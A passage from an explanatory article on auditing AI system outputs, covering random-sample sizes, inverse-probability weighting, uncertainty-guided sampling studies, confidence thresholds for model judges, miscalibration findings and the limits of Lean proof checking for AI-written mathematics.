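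If the errors have no feature that a reviewer can recognise, the audit will measure the error rate but won't reveal that the errors form a group. It can also miss small groups. A 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one error from a group only if the group contains at least about 300 errors, and a single error doesn't show a pattern. The guided searches described earlier can find such errors with fewer checks, but they can't estimate how common the errors are.

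Random selection also makes an attack harder to hide. If someone sends 1,000 inputs of the kind the system handles badly, the system will accept about 381 errors. A 1% audit would check about ten of these outputs and find about four errors. If the stated confidence of 0.98 were accurate, the expected number would be 0.2. The chance that the audit finds none of the errors is about 2%, provided that outsiders can't predict which outputs the operator will check.

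### How many checks an audit needs

If a share p of the accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. An operator who finds no errors in 300 random checks can therefore put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, in the statistician's sense of a method that is right at least 95% of the time. The number of checks needed is about 3 ÷ p, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Every error found raises the requirement:

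| Errors found | Checks needed for a bound of 1% | Checks needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The operator has to choose the number of checks in advance. Someone who keeps checking until the figures look good will declare a bad system safe more than 5% of the time.

A good system can also fail the audit. If its true error rate is 0.5%, 300 checks will find no errors only 22% of the time, so an operator who expects a few errors should plan a larger audit. The bound also applies only to the average error rate across the outputs sampled. To put the error rate of a particular group below 1%, the operator needs 300 checks within that group, all without errors. If the group makes up 5% of the accepted outputs, a random sample of all accepted outputs would have to include about 6,000 to get 300 from the group.

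Much smaller samples can detect a large change. Suppose the operator spreads the 800 checks evenly over four weeks, or 200 a week, and the error rate among accepted outputs jumps from 2% to 6%. The expected number of errors found each week rises from 4 to 12. An alarm that goes off at nine errors in a week would catch the jump in the first week about 85% of the time, and would go off by mistake in about 2% of normal weeks.

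### Weighting errors by their chance of selection

Once some outputs are more likely to be checked than others, the share of errors among the checked outputs no longer estimates the overall error rate. The operator can correct for this by recording each output's chance of selection, π, and counting each error found as 1 ÷ π errors:

estimated errors = Σ (1 ÷ π), summed over the errors found

An error on an output with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 errors, most of them on outputs that nobody checked. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In the example, suppose that a mistake on 8,000 of the accepted outputs would be especially harmful, and the operator raises their chance of selection to 5%. If their error rate is also 2%, the expected results are:

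| | Outputs | Chance of selection | Checked | Errors found | Each stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Accepted, high stakes | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Accepted, other | 72,000 | 1% | 720 | 14.4 | 100 | 1,440 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 21,120 | 6,022.4 | | 7,600 |

About 29% of the checked outputs are wrong, but the weighted estimate gives the true rate of 7.6%. The estimate is right on average even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated, because the weights depend only on how the operator chose which outputs to check.

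A random check can estimate the total number of errors only if every output has some chance of selection. If the operator never checks outputs above 0.99 confidence, errors found elsewhere can't show how many errors those outputs contain. Very small chances also make the estimate unstable, because finding one error in an output with a one in 10,000 chance of selection adds 10,000 to the estimate.

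### Why uncertainty-based checks need a random part

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, worked out how to choose these chances when a model's predictions are available for every case. One of their examples is a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election. A model predicts everyone's answer, and the researchers collect real answers mainly from people whose predictions are uncertain. For any average of this kind, their estimate is

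average of f over all cases + (1 ÷ N) × Σ (y − f) ÷ π, summed over the cases checked

where f is the prediction, y is the truth and N is the number of cases. The second term corrects the predictions using the cases where the truth is known. For an audit, let y be 1 if an output is wrong and 0 if it is right. If f is 0 for every output, the formula becomes the weighted count above, divided by N.

The estimate varies least when π, the chance of checking an output, is proportional to the square root of the expected value of (y − f)². For the weighted count, this expected value is the output's chance of being wrong. An output with a 30% chance of error should be √(0.30 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.9 times, as likely to be checked as one with a 2% chance. In the example, there are four times as many accepted outputs as doubtful ones, so the accepted outputs should get slightly more than half of all the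 checks. Checking only the doubtful outputs makes sense for finding as many errors as possible, but not for estimating the error rate.

Nobody knows the true chance of error for each output, so in practice the rule has to rely on a measure of the model's uncertainty. Zrnic and Candès point out the danger. If the model is almost certain about a case and badly wrong, the case has almost no chance of selection, and the estimate becomes extremely unstable. They therefore mix the uncertainty-based rule with a uniform one, which gives every case the same chance:

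π = (1 − τ) × uncertainty-based chance + τ × uniform chance

The mixing constant τ is between 0 and 1. Zrnic and Candès tune it on past data if they have any, and use 0.5 when they choose cases one at a time. With τ at 0.5 and a uniform chance of 1%, every output has at least a 0.5% chance of selection, so each error found counts as at most 200 errors.

In their experiments, Zrnic and Candès needed up to 80% fewer labels, and sometimes fewer still, than a classical method that ignores the model's predictions. Some of that reduction comes from the predictions and would remain if the cases were chosen uniformly at random. Later work suggests that choosing cases by uncertainty can help little or even make estimates worse. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) trained a model on a small part of the election survey, so its uncertainty scores were poor.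 Choosing cases by those scores gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling, though the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should.

Li and colleagues propose estimating how good the uncertainty scores are and moving towards uniform sampling when they are bad. With enough data and a reliable estimate of the best mix, the result is at least as precise as uniform sampling. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the original survey experiment with different mixes. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mix, and it did about as well or better on three other datasets. Sfyraki and Wang also prove that the selection probability under a certain learning rule converges to a constant, but that rule doesn't use information about the current case, so the proof doesn't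 show that uncertainty is useless.

An operator looking for high-confidence errors has another reason to sample mainly uniformly from the accepted outputs. Uncertainty scores are most useful for choosing what to check when they are accurate, but the audit is meant to find outputs whose scores are inaccurate.

### A guarantee about the average

An operator can also use a random sample to set the review threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) did this for language models that judge which of two texts is better. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. The models were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of them trained with calibration rewards.

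Jung and colleagues chose the thresholds using 500 examples that people had already judged. For a single model, the procedure is:

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count how often the model disagrees with the human majority on the examples above the threshold.
3. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count, at the 90% level.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before this upper limit exceeds the target.

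They tested it on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement:

| How the threshold was set | Splits that met the target | Share of items judged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the 500 examples | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Upper limit, all three models | 90.8% | 55.7% |

A threshold that only just meets the target on the sample misses it on new items about half the time. Using the upper limit instead leaves a margin for chance, but it meant the system gave no verdict on 44% of the items.

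The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of the samples an operator might draw, the accepted verdicts will agree with the human majority at the target rate or better. It applies only when new items come from the same source as the sample. Jung and colleagues also tested a mild departure from this condition, with answers from different chat models in the sample and the new items, and the system still met the target more than 90% of the time. A verdict that agrees with the majority can still be wrong, although the system tended to withhold verdicts on items that people also disagreed about.

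The guarantee is also an average over all accepted items, so it can hold even when accuracy is low in one group. Suppose the operator in the example labels 500 random outputs. About 400 of them are accepted outputs, and these contain about eight errors. The upper limit on the error rate is then 3.2%, so the operator could truthfully promise 96% accuracy, even though accuracy in the weak group would still be 62%. Nearly all of the eight errors would come from that group, but the procedure would not reveal this because it uses only the number of errors. Running it separately for each group would solve this if the operator already knew the groups and had enough labels for each.

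### Where confidence gave no guidance

*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested on a small scale whether confidence alone can show where a model needs help. Okutomi asked GPT-4.1 mini, a model without calibration training, 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 subject areas, each with three different prompts. The first prompt forced the model to answer, the second let it abstain, and the third also let it abstain but told it to criticise its own reasoning first.

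Okutomi then ranked the subject areas by how much the self-criticism prompt improved on forced answers, and compared this ranking with several possible predictors. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Predictor | Needs correct answers? | Correlation with improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the stated confidence | No | −0.07 | −0.72 to 0.73 |
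| Change in confidence between prompts | No | −0.04 | −0.65 to 0.64 |
| Share of confident errors | Yes | 0.71 | 0.18 to 0.97 |
| Error rate | Yes | 0.85 | 0.52 to 1.00 |

With only 11 areas, the intervals are so wide that the predictors that don't use labels could be quite useful or quite misleading. The high correlation for the error rate is also partly a result of the scoring method. Okutomi scored answers by squared error, so a wrong answer with 0.9 confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, while an abstention gets 0.25. An area with many confident errors therefore has more to gain from abstention. Still, an operator who wanted to know which areas would benefit had to check answers against the truth.

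Letting the model abstain reduced confident errors (wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8) from 21.1% to 2.8% of questions. But the model then answered only 42.7% of the questions, and the share it answered correctly fell by about half, from 63.9% to 31.8%. With the self-criticism prompt, the model answered more questions (57.1%) but made more confident errors (6.4%), and the prompt made the scores worse in three subject areas.

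Okutomi also looked for a warning sign of confident errors in models' internal states. If these errors were fragile, slightly disturbing the input should change the internal state more than it does for confident right answers. Okutomi added random noise to the numerical form of 40 questions of each type and found no clear difference in any of three models. This fits the earlier finding that many wrong answers recur every time the question is asked. However, GPT-4.1 mini's internal states are not public, so Okutomi tested other models on questions that GPT-4.1 mini had confidently got right or wrong. Those models may have answered differently, so the result is weak evidence about their own confident errors.

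### Proofs that a computer has checked

In some fields, a program can check every output, regardless of the model's confidence. Software tests do this for code, and proof checkers do it for mathematics. Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in the language of Lean, the best-known proof checker, so that a computer can verify each step. The checker wasn't trained on the texts the model learned from, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes.

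On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model that reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, although about 45% of all the manuscripts did. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks an argument, since the faulty step would not pass. But the withdrawals are weak evidence about whether the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable, because all three go back to a single error, and an error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a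 manuscript without code. Three in 722 is also not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody chose at random which manuscripts to examine.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one the author meant. Xena gives an example of two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the coded statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement. This mistake could do no harm, because no proof of a false statement would pass. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

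The mismatch can also be obvious. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. Someone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that the main result was verified would be wrong about 13% of the time. Checking the statements of 30 randomly chosen results would have turned up about four mismatches.

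For other results, the statement itself is hard to check. Stating the Hodge conjecture formally takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The conjecture was a famous open problem when the post appeared. The startup Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

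Someone also has to run the checker. Xena reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores. The checker can have faults too, and Lean's developers have had to repair a bug that could have let false proofs through. These are reasons for people to check the statement and the set-up, and to leave the steps of the proof to the computer.

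### Cost, delay and mistaken reviewers

Most outputs have no such checker, so the operator has to pay people to review them. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold from the formula given earlier is 0.95. The 16 errors found in the 800 random checks are worth 320 reviews, so the net cost is 480 reviews, or eight hours of work. If the audit reveals the weak group, reviewing all 4,000 of its outputs prevents errors worth about 30,000 reviews. If there is no weak group, the operator gets only an estimate of the error rate for the eight hours. That is still cheap here, but if each output took an expert a day to check, bounding the error rate at 0.1% would take 3,000 days of work.

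An operator may also have to wait to learn whether an output was correct. A lender learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays, and the Swedish breast screening trial had to follow women in cancer registries for two years. In such cases, the operator should choose the sample at the start and follow every case to the end. If half of all errors come to light within three months and the rest within two years, a count at three months will show only half the true error rate. By the time the full count is available, the operator may have replaced the model. An expert can give an early warning by judging each sampled case provisionally, and comparing these judgments with the eventual outcomes shows how far to trust such judgments next time.

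Reviewers make mistakes as well. If they miss a share m of the errors and wrongly reject a share r of the right outputs, an audit will on average report an error rate of

e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × r

where e is the true rate. With e at 2%, m at 10% and r at 2%, the reported rate is 3.8%, and more than half of the reported errors are false alarms. When errors are rare, wrongly rejecting right outputs distorts the result much more than missing errors does. This is fairly cheap to fix, because a second reviewer has to look only at the 30 or so outputs that the first one rejected. Missed errors are harder to correct, since they could be anywhere among the other 770. The operator can estimate how many there are by slipping outputs with known errors into the queue.

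Reviewers should not see the system's confidence or know which outputs it accepted, because either could lead them to expect a right answer. Replacing the reviewers with a language model may fail to catch the system's most confident errors, because the model can repeat nearly all of them, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with Jev.

For some tasks, people don't agree on the correct answer either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared individual human raters with the rounded average of the other raters on six sets of essays, dialogues and answers, and the grades matched only 51% to 73% of the time. An AI grader that matched the average perfectly would therefore still show a large error rate if it were audited against one rater. The operator would need several raters for each sampled output, and the 300 checks for a 1% bound would mean little unless the raters first agreed on what counts as an error.
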